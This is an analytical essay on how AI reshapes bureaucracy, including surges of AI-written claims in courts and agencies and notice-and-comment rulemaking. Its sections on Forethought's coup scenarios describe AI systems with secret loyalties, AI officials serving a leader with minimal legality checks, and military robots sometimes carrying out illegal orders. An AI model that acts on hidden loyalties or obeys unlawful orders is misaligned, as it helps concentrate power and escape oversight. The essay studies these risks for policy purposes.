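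The 2023 version of *State Capacity as an Organizational Problem* also used the spread of the telegraph, but the final estimates use travel times alone, so they do not show how much the telegraph contributed.

Other results suggest that monitoring was one reason for the growth. The effect was concentrated among managers and clerks, whose work was harder to check from a distance than a labourer's, and in the tax bureaus, where corruption was a particular risk. This evidence is indirect, though. Mastrorocco and Teso accept that faster communication may also have helped by letting Washington advise local officials on difficult problems.

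Politicians used the railroads to monitor officials, not the general public, so the study is only a partial guide to AI surveillance. Its findings give some reason for optimism. In counties with faster connections to Washington, fewer white-collar staff left their jobs, and fewer employees shared a surname with a colleague, a rough sign of family connections. Local offices were more likely to have their own manager. After the Civil War, offices in these counties also employed a larger share of people born in the South, whom Washington had reason to distrust.

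Politicians who could check on their staff had less need to hire loyal friends. The federal government grew and became less personal, while Congress, the courts and elections survived. The study is much better evidence for the prediction that AI monitoring will enlarge the state than for the prediction that society will lose control of the state.

### From clerks to software designers

Political scientists use the term "street-level bureaucrat" for an official who deals directly with the public and has a lot of discretion, such as a welfare worker or a police officer. Bovens and Zouridis trace how such officials disappeared from the Dutch student grants system.

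For much of the twentieth century, officials could decide student grants largely as they saw fit. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. When the head of the department saw a student arrive at the office by car, he decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for their own education. But many officials also knew the students and sometimes called them to ask how they were doing.

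Computers arrived in the mid-1960s and were first used to store information and print decisions. By the early 1980s, the computer proposed a decision and the official usually pressed a button to accept it. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. In 1986 a new law set out the assessment in detail, and staff then mostly typed students' forms into the computer. Later, students began entering the information themselves, and the system could get their parents' incomes from the tax authorities.

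The result is a system-level bureaucracy, in which software handles routine cases from start to finish. The remaining staff design and maintain the software, manage the process, answer questions or deal with objections. They look at an individual case only if the citizen complains.

Automation leaves less room for petty despotism by clerks, since a computer's decision does not depend on whether a clerk saw someone arrive by car. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research on similar agencies that found the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when software fully supported them.

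But discretion moves to the designers, who have to turn vague legal terms into exact instructions. The designers of the student grants system interpreted the rules on travel expenses in a way that an administrative court later rejected, which shows that courts can check software just as they check clerks. Checking software may even be easier in one respect, because correcting the program can correct every similar case, while a ruling against one clerk may not change what the others do.

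Bovens and Zouridis also suggest that parliament review the software before an agency uses it, and that agencies publish their decision rules online. They propose hardship clauses to let people raise circumstances that the program does not recognise. Without these clauses, they warn, a system can be so rigid that it treats people arbitrarily, even if it is impartial.

They limited their argument to large agencies that apply fairly precise rules to thousands of cases, and left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way. Bullock and colleagues think AGI could remove that limit, because "artificial bureaucrats" could make judgments that fixed rules cannot capture. AI agents might fill the posts in a conventional agency, or a single vast system might copy itself as needed. Either might detect special circumstances that older software would miss.

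The authors worry most about centralised control in such a government. A minister who wants thousands of officials to change how they decide cases has to persuade, instruct and supervise them. With AI officials, the minister might only need to change one model. Unless something spreads control more widely, a handful of people could make decisions for the whole state. Accountability would also get harder, because a court or legislature cannot punish an AI as it can a human official, and a fault in one model could affect many agencies at once.

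### Officials who do not refuse

Even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom might refuse an order, delay carrying it out, warn its intended victim or leak a document. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how a leader could escape this dependence by replacing these people with AI systems loyal to the leader alone. Strikes and civil disobedience might then fail, because the government could manage without the people taking part.

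In one scenario from Forethought, a popular president orders AI into every part of the executive branch and insists that it put presidential directives first, with only minimal checks on whether they are legal. Officials resign and the media protest, but the president goes ahead, and the courts allow it under pressure. Forethought also worries about AI with secret loyalties and about small groups with exclusive access to powerful systems, but an openly loyal AI workforce is the danger most relevant to public administration.

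The scenario assumes that AI surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as strategy and public administration, and that a government is willing to deploy it widely. Rozenshtein argued in 2025 that much less capable AI could still transform the presidency, using tools that already existed or were likely within a few years. He is an affiliate of LawAI, a legal research institute, which lists him as now also working for the AI company Anthropic.

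Rozenshtein's argument starts from the unitary executive theory, which holds that the US president should control everything the executive branch does. In practice, no president can supervise nearly three million employees. When Eisenhower won the 1952 election, Harry Truman predicted that the former general would give orders and nothing would happen: "Poor Ike—it won't be a bit like the Army." Civil servants can delay orders or interpret them unhelpfully. Rozenshtein, who used to work at the Justice Department, adds that they often do not know what the president wants.

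A developer could train an AI model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, and agencies could check every memo against it. The model could produce a presidential opinion on a wetlands permit or an organic food label, even if the president had never thought about either. The president would review a sample of its answers from time to time to keep it accurate. Executive Functions' *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with Rozenshtein, calls this a presidential "oracle". DiNapoli (2026), responding to the lecture, considers how a model centred on the Oval Office would affect official records as well as decisions.

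Rozenshtein calls this arrangement the "unitary artificial executive". It could make emergency powers or perfect enforcement far more effective, because every agency would follow the same instructions at once. He suggests that the bureaucracy's slowness and independence, which supporters of presidential control see as a defect, may help protect the country from tyranny.

The democratic objection to this is that officials who delay orders can block lawful policies that people voted for, as well as abuses. If a new president promises faster disability payments, it is hard to see why a clerk should be able to delay them. Obedience is not always a danger. The harder problem is how to keep officials who will carry out lawful orders promptly but refuse unlawful ones.

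AI might also be less obedient to presidents than Rozenshtein expects. The Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* (2026) argues that automation is entrenching the bureaucracy. Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in April 2026. If an agency came to depend on an old system that nobody dared to switch off, a new president could find that system as hard to redirect as the civil servants it replaced.

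### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Forethought does not expect AI officials to be slavishly loyal by default. It thinks there will be pressure to make them follow the law and ethical norms, especially in government and the armed forces, where people will look closely at what they do. It recommends that developers train AI to obey the law and to refuse to help with a coup.

In principle, AI officials that refuse illegal orders could protect people better than a human civil service does. A clerk who refuses may lose a job they need, but an AI has no livelihood to lose, and if one copy of a model refuses, the other copies probably will too. This protection is fragile because the copies share the same model. A leader would have to intimidate human officials one by one, but could remove every AI refusal at once by changing the model.

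It is also unclear what AI should do when its instructions conflict. In another of Forethought's scenarios, military robots learn to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody makes clear which comes first, so they sometimes carry out illegal orders. Rozenshtein says nobody has yet worked out how to teach a model what following the law means. Lawyers often disagree about that themselves. A president's lawyers can usually write a memo saying that an order is legal, and an AI official would have to decide whether they were right.

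Congress could require its own approval before agencies use powerful AI, or require a human to approve important decisions. Rozenshtein doubts that either would be easy. A president could veto the law or interpret it narrowly, and the human might just approve whatever the AI recommended. Bovens and Zouridis cite research that gives some reason for the last concern. It found that most errors occurred when software gave officials only partial support, because the officials relied on it too heavily.

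Judges could rule that the Constitution allows Congress to regulate AI in the executive branch, or that due process requires meaningful human oversight. They have stopped presidents before, including in some of the detention cases after 2001. But they usually defer to the president in emergencies and on national security, where secrecy can keep them from learning what an AI system did. LawAI's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (2026), which Rozenshtein co-wrote, warns that the legal risks of using advanced AI in the executive branch still receive too little attention.

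Forethought acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, so it favours some that no leader can remove alone, such as terms of service that a supplier enforces through the technology itself. It also wants governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent companies, so that altering one model would not give anyone control of the whole state. These proposals would move some of the power to refuse an order from civil servants to the companies that supply the AI replacing them.

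## Surges of AI-written claims in courts and public services

Samuel Hammond's prediction that AI-written claims would swamp courts and agencies is the part of his forecast with the most evidence so far. It rests on the idea that many public services stay manageable only because they are hard to use.

Scholars of public administration call the difficulty of dealing with the state "administrative burden", and divide it into learning, compliance and psychological costs. Suppose a job centre refuses to pay part of a woman's rent. She has to find out that she can object, write the objection, collect the supporting papers, and put up with weeks of unfriendly letters. A chatbot can explain the rule, write the objection and answer the letters.

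If a woman is disputing €300 and has a one-in-four chance of winning, objecting is worth €75 to her on average. She will probably give up if objecting takes two evenings that she values at €100, but not if a chatbot reduces the cost to €5. Her neighbour, who has a one-in-fifty chance of winning the same amount, would also object at that cost, because the chance is worth €6. The office then has to read both objections before it knows which one is right.

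### The flooding study

The broadest survey of such surges is *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026). Its co-author is Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation, not Samuel Hammond. The paper defines agentic flooding as what happens when AI agents cause a surge in the volume or complexity of requests to a government service, and the surge substantially strains the service. It counts ordinary chatbots as agents, since most can now use tools such as web search.

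Quantitative flooding means more requests. Qualitative flooding means that each request takes more work, for example because the average complaint has grown from two pages to forty. Limiting each person to one complaint would help with the number of complaints but not their length.

Schmitz and colleagues had an AI model with web search go through 13 areas of government in each of 12 countries, and it listed 2,288 services that might be affected. They kept a service only if AI could plausibly make it cheaper to use, there was evidence that demand had changed accordingly, and a government body or reputable outside source attributed the change to AI. After human review, 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions remained.

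Officials blamed AI in 58 of the 84 cases. Requests became more complex in 76 cases, more numerous in 50, and both in 42. In 87% of cases, people had a chatbot write legally sophisticated text and then handled the rest of the process themselves. There was no clear sign yet of AI agents navigating government websites on their own.

The 84 cases do not show how common flooding is, and the best individual cases are more informative than the total. The search missed services where nobody had publicly blamed AI and probably included some where AI was wrongly blamed. Only 25 cases have figures for volume over time, and some of the surges began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Schmitz and colleagues therefore make no causal claims, though they argue that any other explanation would require many officials in different countries to have independently made the same mistake. But overstretched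 offices everywhere have similar reasons to blame a new technology, because doing so supports requests for more money and draws attention away from their own decisions.

### Americans suing without a lawyer

People can bring a civil case in a US federal court without a lawyer. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. At least one side represented itself in about 11% of cases from 2005 to 2022, and then the share rose quickly.

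| Fiscal year | Self-represented cases | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2022 (average) | 23,210 | about 11% |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% |

The rise was concentrated in cases where the hardest part is writing a clear complaint, such as civil rights and foreclosure, and was almost absent in fields like patents. In all but six states, 2025 had more self-represented cases than any year from 2005 to 2022.

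Shah and Levy also ran a commercial AI-text detector on 200 complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026, including some written by lawyers. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. The share it flagged then rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found a similar rise in self-represented plaintiffs, whose share of cases grew by less than a tenth of a percentage point a year before ChatGPT and by about three points a year after it. People slowly discovering a new tool would produce this kind of gradual acceleration.

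Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers household debt, which reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, as another possible explanation for the surge. People who fall behind on their debts get sued and cannot afford a lawyer. But if debt were the cause, the number of self-represented defendants should have risen, and it fell from an average of 4,650 a year to 3,896. The number of cases in which only the plaintiff was self-represented nearly doubled.

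The same critique's political explanation, that federal agencies cut back on enforcement in 2025, fits better. By October, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dismissed or rolled back 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had frozen new litigation. People who could no longer count on an agency may have sued for themselves, which would explain why the largest jump came in 2025. But the cutbacks cannot explain why the self-represented share had already reached 14.5% in 2024, before the new administration took office. AI probably accounts for much of the rise, with politics adding to it in 2025.

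Georgetown Law is also right that AI detectors make mistakes, particularly with text that people have paraphrased or partly written themselves. The detector wrongly flagged only one of 800 older complaints, which suggests that it seldom mistakes old legal prose for AI, but this result does not show how many AI-assisted complaints it misses.

The average self-represented case now generates 23.3 entries on the court's record, such as motions and orders, in its first 180 days, up from 16.9. The average for cases with lawyers on both sides rose from 18.2 to 22.5, so lawyers are probably writing more as well. There are also more self-represented cases, so the total number of entries in them per court was up 158% by the spring of 2025. Courts did not visibly slow down, since about the same proportion of self-represented cases ended within 180 days as before the pandemic.

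Self-represented parties won clear victories in under 1% of the cases that ended within 180 days, both before and after ChatGPT's release, although settlements rose from about 20% to 23%. Cohen-Sasson found that judges dismissed 61.1% of complaints with signs of AI drafting and 53.6% of those without. The apparently AI-drafted complaints cited more law and came more often from first-time filers, so a few habitual litigants cannot account for them. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Levy said it was unclear whether people were getting more access to justice in any substantive sense.

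Shah and Levy fear that people are using AI to overwhelm agencies with lawsuits, because plaintiffs' costs have fallen and agencies' costs have not. They list immigration and benefit appeals among the categories with the largest increases. But Cohen-Sasson found that the share of plaintiffs representing themselves fell by 3.7 percentage points in immigration cases and 2.3 points in Social Security cases. There is good evidence that AI is burdening American courts, but much weaker evidence that it is burdening the agencies they oversee.

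### German social courts

Germany has separate courts for disputes over pensions, health insurance, basic income support and other benefits. People claiming benefits pay no court fees. A lawsuit often takes more than a year, so someone who might lose their home in the meantime can make an urgent application. The court then decides provisionally whether the claim is more likely than not to be right.

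*KI belastet Sozialgerichte und gefährdet Ansprüche* (2026), by the judges' association Neue Richter*innenvereinigung, reports a 55% rise in urgent applications to the social courts of one German state, North Rhine-Westphalia. Schmitz and colleagues give 55% as the rise in the courts' whole caseload in 2025, and report that some of the courts largely attribute it to AI. Ordinary lawsuits in the state rose by only 9.3%, to 66,308, according to the state justice ministry's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (JM NRW, 2026). The same courts had received 80,052 lawsuits in 2016. Nationally, new social court cases fell by 182,099 between 2010 and 2024, according to the welfare association VdK (2026), so the surge started from a low base.

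Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026) records 1,080 urgent applications in 2025, up from 705 the year before, with the increase starting in the second half of the year. The court thinks AI was largely responsible. Many applicants had no lawyer and sent extremely long texts, some of which relied on rulings that did not exist. But the court also mentions that a regional authority had changed its practice on paying for nursery assistants, which led mostly to urgent applications. The court has also handled higher volumes before. In 2016 it received 1,273 urgent applications over basic income support alone, compared with 728 in 2025.

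Duisburg's backlog grew by 4.4% in 2025, more because the court lost judges than because of chatbots. The court had the equivalent of 29.4 full-time judges, down from 31.3 in 2024, and closed 8% fewer cases. Each judge closed about 353 cases, compared with 360 the year before. If the court had kept all its judges and each had still closed 353 cases, it would have closed about 11,040. It received 10,850, so its backlog would have shrunk.

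Other courts coped better. *Geschäftsentwicklung des Sozialgerichts Detmold im Jahr 2025* reports that new cases at the Sozialgericht Detmold rose by 11%, but its backlog fell by 1.4%. The Sozialgericht Gelsenkirchen closed 11.6% more cases than the year before, and urgent cases took about as long as they used to, according to its *Pressemappe 2026* (2026).

Sell (2026) reports in *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* that urgent applications against job centres rose by 125% in the first seven months of 2026 compared with the same months of 2025, with increases in all 16 states. In August 2026, the president of the Federal Social Court warned that AI could block the justice system, in an interview with Rath (2026) published as *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht*.

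Lawsuits against job centres rose by only 19% over the same months, and objections, which people make to the job centre itself, by 31%. Chatbots may partly explain the difference. Neue Richter*innenvereinigung complains that chatbots sometimes tell people to make an urgent application to a court before asking the job centre for the benefit. But people running out of money also have good reason to choose the fastest procedure. Sell cites a study that suggests growing financial pressure is one cause, and the head of a claimants' organisation, who says job centres have become much harsher. No German figures yet separate these causes.

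### A risk matrix for public services

Schmitz and colleagues suggest 13 factors for judging how exposed a service is to flooding. Five concern how likely a flood is, and the other eight concern how much harm it would do, including harm from the government's response. They did not test the factors or use them to score their own cases. The table groups the factors and applies them to urgent applications in German social courts.

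| Factors | Urgent applications | Effect on risk |
|---|---|---|
| What AI can do, and who can afford it | Free chatbots can write the application | Raises it |
| How easily AI can deal with the service | Courts accept free text, sometimes thousands of pages | Raises it |
| How much effort people used to need | They had to write to a court, often without finding a specialist lawyer | Raises it |
| What people can gain | Money for rent and food, with no fee to lose | Raises it |
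| How well the service can absorb a surge | Judges decide each case, though they handled more in the past | Mixed |
| Which responses the law allows | Courts have to examine every submission | Raises it |
| How much room there is in budgets | Each case takes up a judge's time, and a success may cost benefits | Raises it |

On this reading, a surge was very likely, and its severity depended mainly on whether the courts could handle it. Parking permit applications would score much lower, because the form has a few fixed boxes, a driver needs only one permit, and AI would save perhaps five minutes.

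Schmitz and colleagues think the most exposed services are those that offer people significant money but were once hard to use, including courts and tax administration. A government can check its services for these two features now, without predicting how good AI will become.

### Claims that people were once too discouraged to make

A surge in claims can burden an office and still benefit the people who file them. In 2025, about a third of completed lawsuits against German job centres led to at least a partial correction, according to figures Sell cites. In North Rhine-Westphalia, about a fifth of lawsuits over basic income support succeeded at least in part. Among successful objections to job centres, 51% succeeded because of an error or omission by the administration.

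If AI brings in more of these claims, they will expose mistakes that used to go uncorrected. Such claims are one way a society checks its officials, and the old burdens weakened that check. Schmitz and colleagues cite research showing that some governments tolerate or deliberately maintain burdens that keep people from claiming what they are owed. Budgets can also depend on people not claiming. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions, for example, bases its benefit forecasts on how many eligible people have claimed in the past.

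Some of the additional claims may have merit even if the success rate falls. In Saxony, the share of social court judgments in favour of claimants fell from 23.35% to 21.22% in 2025, according to Medienservice Sachsen, the state's press service. Suppose a court goes from deciding 1,000 cases, with 23% of claimants winning, to deciding 1,190, with 21% winning. The number of winners rises from 230 to about 250, but the court also has to read about 170 more unsuccessful claims.

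Bad AI advice also harms people with valid claims. The German judges' association describes chatbot advice that omits the requirement to register as unemployed before receiving unemployment benefit. Some applicants forward whatever the chatbot writes and ignore the court's requests for documents, so they may lose even if they are entitled to the money. Others wait longer because judges are busy checking invented rulings.

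A few surges are plainly abuse. In Brazil, people have used AI-generated medical certificates to claim disability benefit. Beck-aktuell's *Mein Justizpostfach* (2026) reports that a man in Berlin sent the courts more than 180,000 pages through an official online mailbox until the administrative court stopped him. It is unclear whether he used AI, and people flooded courts with paper long before chatbots existed, but AI makes it much easier to produce 800 pages a day.

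### How a backlog grows and shrinks

Suppose an office can decide 1,000 cases a week and starts receiving 1,200. It falls behind by 200 a week, and after a year it has 10,400 undecided cases. Someone who applies at that point waits more than ten weeks before the office reaches their case.

If AI then lets the office decide a third more cases, it can handle about 1,333 a week, which is 133 more than it receives. If demand stays at 1,200, this fairly modest improvement is enough to clear the backlog in 78 weeks, or a year and a half. If demand rises to 1,400 in the meantime, the backlog starts growing again by 67 cases a week.

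Longer submissions can have the same effect even if the number of applications doesn't rise. If the office still receives 1,000 cases a week but each takes 20% longer to decide, it can finish only 833 a week. After a year it is about 8,700 cases behind.

A fee could clear the original backlog faster than AI. If it deterred a third of the original 1,200 weekly applicants, the office would receive 800 cases a week and catch up in a year. But if 30% of applicants deserved to win, and the fee deterred them at the same rate as the others, it would turn away 120 deserving people a week. That would add up to 6,240 people by the time the office caught up, and the official backlog, then zero, would not include them.

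### Fees, limits and more capacity

Governments had responded explicitly in a little over half of the cases in the flooding study. They added friction, such as fees or limits on access, in 14 cases, made small changes to the service in 13, and introduced their own AI tools in 21.

Fees are attractive because an office that already takes payments can introduce them quickly. Australia's government considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, citing a wave of AI-generated requests. That case calls for some caution, since requests can embarrass the government and ministers therefore have reasons to discourage them whether or not AI wrote them.

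Deutschlandfunk's *Immer mehr KI-Klagen an Sozialgerichten* (2026) reports that the German states of Saxony and Hesse proposed a fee for social court cases in November 2026, and that a welfare association objected. Saxony's justice minister had complained of submissions up to 300 pages long, according to Die Sachsen News' *Bericht* (2026). The state justice ministers then called for measures to protect the courts. They were examining a contribution from people who make AI-written urgent applications, according to Schebitz's *Justizministerkonferenz 2026* (2026), but had not imposed one.

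Such a fee would be hard to apply only to AI-written claims, because courts cannot reliably tell who used a chatbot. Someone who used one because they speak little German may also have a good claim. Refunding the fee to those who win would reduce the unfairness, but an applicant who cannot pay next week's rent may not be able to pay the fee upfront.

After Britain introduced fees of up to £1,200 for employment tribunal cases in 2013, claims fell by about two-thirds. The UK Supreme Court struck the fees down in 2017 because they prevented people from getting justice. But the American surge happened in courts that charge $405 to file a case, about twice the median fee in state courts. Judges can waive the fee for poor litigants, which protects access but makes the fee less effective at deterring large numbers of claims.

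Narrower limits do less harm. A cap on how much one person can send would stop the man with 180,000 pages without affecting anyone with an ordinary dispute. The Netherlands stopped middlemen from collecting fees on certain objections to property valuations, which removed their incentive to file in bulk but left homeowners free to object. Unlike a fee per case, a page limit would address long submissions. But these measures would not help much if most of the surge came from thousands of people with one short claim each.

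Hiring more staff avoids shutting people out. At its rate of about 353 cases per judge, the Duisburg court would have needed between one and two more full-time judges to keep its backlog from growing in 2025. That is a small number for a court serving 2.3 million people, but judges take years to train. In the United States, only Congress can create more federal judgeships, and it has created few since 1990.

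AI could help the judges too. The judges' association in Saxony-Anhalt wants professional AI tools so that submissions of hundreds of pages do not paralyse its members, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *Sachsen-Anhalts Richterbund will KI-generierte Schriftsätze von Bürgern mit KI kontern* (2026). A tool that found the request in a 300-page application and checked whether the cited rulings existed would save a judge a lot of reading and leave the decision to the judge. American federal judges are more restricted. Shah and Levy say that interim guidance from 2024 prohibits them from drafting opinions with AI. Sherman's *Rising Pro Se Filings Push Federal Courts to Examine Case Management* reports that some of them want courts to manage cases better instead of restricting access.

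The Neue Richter*innenvereinigung proposes an assisted online route into the social courts. Before a case reached a judge, the service could check whether the person had already applied to the job centre. This would prevent some of the pointless court applications that chatbots now encourage and help the people who would otherwise make them.

### Estonia's data exchange and digital identity

Estonia goes much further in redesigning services. It is one of four countries in the flooding study with a mandatory digital identity. Estonians use an identity card or a phone to prove their identity online and sign documents, so an office can tell whether ten applications came from ten people or one.

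Since 2001, Estonian agencies have also exchanged data through a system called X-Road. Each agency keeps its own data instead of putting it in a central database. For example, the population register keeps addresses and the tax authority keeps incomes. An agency that needs one of these facts sends an encrypted, signed request to the agency that holds it, and the system logs the exchange.

For example, to get child benefit in a conventional system, parents have to find out about it, fill in a form, and attach a birth certificate and other documents. A chatbot would help them do this, and might add pages about their legal rights. In Estonia, registering the birth is usually enough to start the process. The social insurance agency looks up the family's details, works out which benefits they can receive and sends them an offer, which they accept online. Because parents don't need to write anything,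 AI adds no text. Parents who would never have applied also get the money.

This works because a register can show whether a child exists and who the parents are. Many of the disputes that reach the court in Duisburg, such as whether a rent is reasonable or whether two people living together should count as one household, can't be decided from a register and would still need someone to hear both sides. Paying the simple benefits automatically would leave officials more time for these cases.

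The same connections let the state learn more about people. As a safeguard, Estonia's online government portal has a data tracker that shows people which institutions have looked up their records and when. It uses some of the same technology that lets officials look up those records. A woman who finds that an unfamiliar agency has checked her address can ask it why, and complain to the data protection authority if she gets no good answer. The tracker covers only databases that have been connected to it, and it does not reveal everything the police do in a secret investigation.

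Other countries could not copy this in the middle of a surge. Schmitz and colleagues note that agencies have to coordinate, legislatures often have to change the law, and large projects can take decades. The governments in their dataset had made only small redesigns, such as a South Korean service for checking whether a case number is real.

### Whether the responses will be enough

Schmitz and colleagues think an operational collapse is unlikely, because governments can restrict demand when they have to. Freedman is more pessimistic in *Drowning in slop* (2026), arguing that modern states depend on procedures that are hard to use, often by design, and that AI undermines the assumption that few people will use them. He considers Britain especially vulnerable because it relies heavily on national regulators and tribunals. Complaints to its employment tribunals rose by 39% in the year to March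 2026, and some hearings are now scheduled for 2029.

The 39% figure does not show how many of the complaints involved AI, and a three-year wait must also depend on how many judges and hearing rooms the tribunals have. But Freedman's example is still a warning about timing, because a worker unfairly dismissed in 2026 could have no decision until 2029 even if the government eventually hires enough judges.

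The flooding study's optimism also has a weakness, because it is based largely on earlier surges and the study did not measure whether the new responses worked. The study cites Australia's information fees as a response that appears effective, but elsewhere says only that the government considered them.

The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Freedman mainly fears that panicking governments will suppress demand so harshly that they hurt the people who most need help. Schmitz and colleagues also expect governments to fall back on restrictions, because nothing else works fast enough once a surge has begun. They are probably right that most offices will survive, but those offices may no longer do their job. A social court that met its deadlines by frightening off poor claimants would be hollowed out, even though its statistics had improved.

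Samuel Hammond expects overload to weaken the state relative to society, but restrictions on access could have a different result. The job centre would keep its power to refuse a claim, while the person refused would again find it hard to challenge the decision, after a few years in which AI had made this easier.

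## AI-written comments on proposed rules

Courts and benefit offices decide individual cases. Agencies that write general rules also receive many letters, because US law requires them to invite public comments before they make a rule final.

### How a US agency makes a rule

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out the usual procedure, called notice-and-comment rulemaking. Suppose the Department of Transportation wants new trucks to stop in a shorter distance.

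1. The department publishes the proposed rule.
2. It opens a docket, a public file that holds the proposal, the technical and economic studies behind it, and every comment that arrives.
3. Anyone can send in facts or arguments, whether they make brakes, run a trucking firm or live beside a motorway.
4. The department considers the comments, decides whether to change the rule, and publishes the final version with its reasons and its answers to the significant objections.
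5. Opponents can sue. A court can strike the rule down as "arbitrary and capricious" if the department ignored a significant comment.

If a trucking firm submits test results showing that the new brakes lock on ice, the department can change the rule or explain why the results don't persuade it. If it does neither, it may lose in court. Because comments aren't counted as votes, one set of test results can matter more than 100,000 postcards.

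An agency normally has to go through the same steps to repeal a rule as to issue one. In 1983 the Supreme Court rejected the road-safety agency's repeal of a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts because the agency had not adequately explained its decision.

The procedure can be very slow. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) describes how the Environmental Protection Agency recently took three years to change one number, the federal limit on fine particles in the air. The agency received 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page introduction to the rule, although the 1946 act asks only for a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. One employee spending a minute on each comment would have needed nearly six years of full-time work to read them all.

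Agencies therefore save time by giving most attention to comments from well-resourced parties who frame their objections in ways that threaten a lawsuit. Most other comments are copies of form letters, and many people a rule would affect never hear about it.

### Why the cost of commenting mattered

James Broughel, an economist and board member of the Fulcrum Foundation, a think tank that works on state regulation, argues in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026) that agencies used to benefit from the difficulty and expense of writing a good comment. A detailed comment required expert knowledge and perhaps a lawyer, so few people would write one unless they had a stake in the rule and something worth saying. Agencies couldn't observe either directly, but they could infer both from the effort.

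He cites a survey of 52 program offices by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress. Almost all the offices reported that comments had led to at least some substantive changes in final rules. Officials were describing their own openness to criticism and may have overstated it, but the survey suggests that the procedure is more than a formality.

The expense also kept people out of the process. Broughel acknowledges that the largest regulated firms have long dominated it, and he cites the legal scholar Wendy Wagner's work on "information capture", in which rich parties fill a docket with more technical material than anyone else can afford to answer. AI makes that tactic available to almost anyone.

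### The exchange between Caputo and Broughel

Broughel was replying to *AGI's Bureaucratic Future*, an essay by Nick Caputo, a law professor at Johns Hopkins University, in the online magazine *Pax Machina*. Caputo defines bureaucracy as "society's system for perceiving, reasoning, deciding, and remembering at scale". He expects AI to improve all four, and argues that government bureaucracy will probably survive powerful AI and may grow along with it. Both men reject Séb Krier's idea that personal AI agents could negotiate private agreements to replace common rules.

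Caputo also thinks AI could make government more "scrutable", meaning easier for outsiders to understand. He uses the word as roughly the opposite of Scott's legibility. As agencies took on more technical problems, courts lost the ability to judge their decisions and checked their procedures instead. Agencies responded by producing longer records, which made the agencies even harder to understand.

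His law article proposes using AI at three points in the comment process. A chatbot would explain a proposed rule, citing the docket, to the people the rule would affect. A second tool would help them turn a complaint into a comment the agency has to answer, by asking what they dispute and what evidence they have. The agency would then use AI to group comments by the issues they raise and answer each group. The agency could count identical letters as a sign of public interest without treating each as separate evidence.

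Broughel objects that this plan improves an agency's tools without changing what its officials want. If a minister has already decided to approve a pipeline, better software will produce a more convincing justification for it. Caputo's plan assumes that the reasoning in the published record is what led to the decision, whereas Broughel thinks officials mostly decide outside the public process and treat it as a formality.

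Caputo replied in a note at the top of Broughel's article. He agreed that agencies need the right incentives and that legal reforms are probably necessary. But he said AI might itself create those incentives, because Congress, courts and the public could use it to check agencies' decisions directly.

This is a partial answer, because an AI model that reads the docket can't find a motive that nobody wrote down. But it can test whether the stated reasons hold up. Suppose a rule costs $800 million and would prevent 100 deaths. It passes a cost-benefit test if the agency values each life at $10 million, but fails at $7 million. A congressional aide who found this out in five minutes could ask why the agency chose the higher figure, whatever its real motive was. Caputo concedes, though, that AI can't compel legislators to supervise an agency if they would rather not.

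### Comments as a market for lemons

Broughel's other argument is based on economist George Akerlof's work on the used car market. Sellers know whether a car is a "lemon", a bad car that looks fine, but buyers don't, so buyers will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, which lowers the average quality of the cars for sale. Buyers then offer even less, and in the worst case only lemons remain.

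The same thing could happen to comments. Suppose the agency with the brake rule can investigate 100 detailed comments. Fifty trucking firms have useful knowledge, but each has to spend $3,000 on tests to prove it and $5,000 on a lawyer to write it up. Getting the rule fixed would be worth $20,000 to each firm. Another 950 people have nothing useful to say but would each gain $1,000 if the agency investigated their comment, perhaps because the investigation would delay the rule. AI then cuts the cost of writing a comment from $5,000 to $50.

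| | Trucking firm with tests | Bluffer |
|---|---|---|
| Cost before AI | $8,000 | $5,000 |
| Expected gain before AI | $20,000 | $1,000 |
| Cost with AI | $3,050 | $50 |
| Expected gain with AI, if everyone writes | $2,000 | $100 |

Before AI, only the 50 firms write, and the agency investigates all of their comments. With AI, 1,000 comments arrive and all look expert, so the agency investigates 100 chosen at random. A firm now has a 10% chance of getting its $20,000, which is worth $2,000, less than the tests cost. The firms therefore stop commenting, even though AI has cut their costs by more than half, and the agency spends all its time investigating bluffs.

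Sorting the comments well could prevent this. If the agency had a tool that removed half the bluffs and kept every real comment, a firm's chance would rise to about 19%, worth about $3,800, and commenting would pay again. If the tool also removed half the real comments because it couldn't distinguish them from bluffs, the chance would fall back to 10%. Caputo's proposal therefore depends on AI recognising whether a comment is true, which is harder than recognising its topic.

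The example also leaves out people who know something useful without running any tests. A driver who has felt the new brakes lock on ice could not have paid a lawyer $5,000 to say so. With AI, the driver can send a clear comment for $50, but the agency has to find it among the bluffs.

An agency could give more weight to raw test data, sworn statements or commenters it already trusts, much as used-car buyers rely on warranties and a dealer's reputation to avoid lemons. But this would favour the large firms that already dominate the comment process.

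An agency can't walk away as a car buyer can, because it risks losing in court if it ignores every expert-looking comment. If 1,000 distinct objections each took three hours to answer, the answers alone would take one employee a year and a half. A flood of AI-written comments might therefore make agencies slower and more defensive before it made them stop reading.

### Fake and AI-written campaigns

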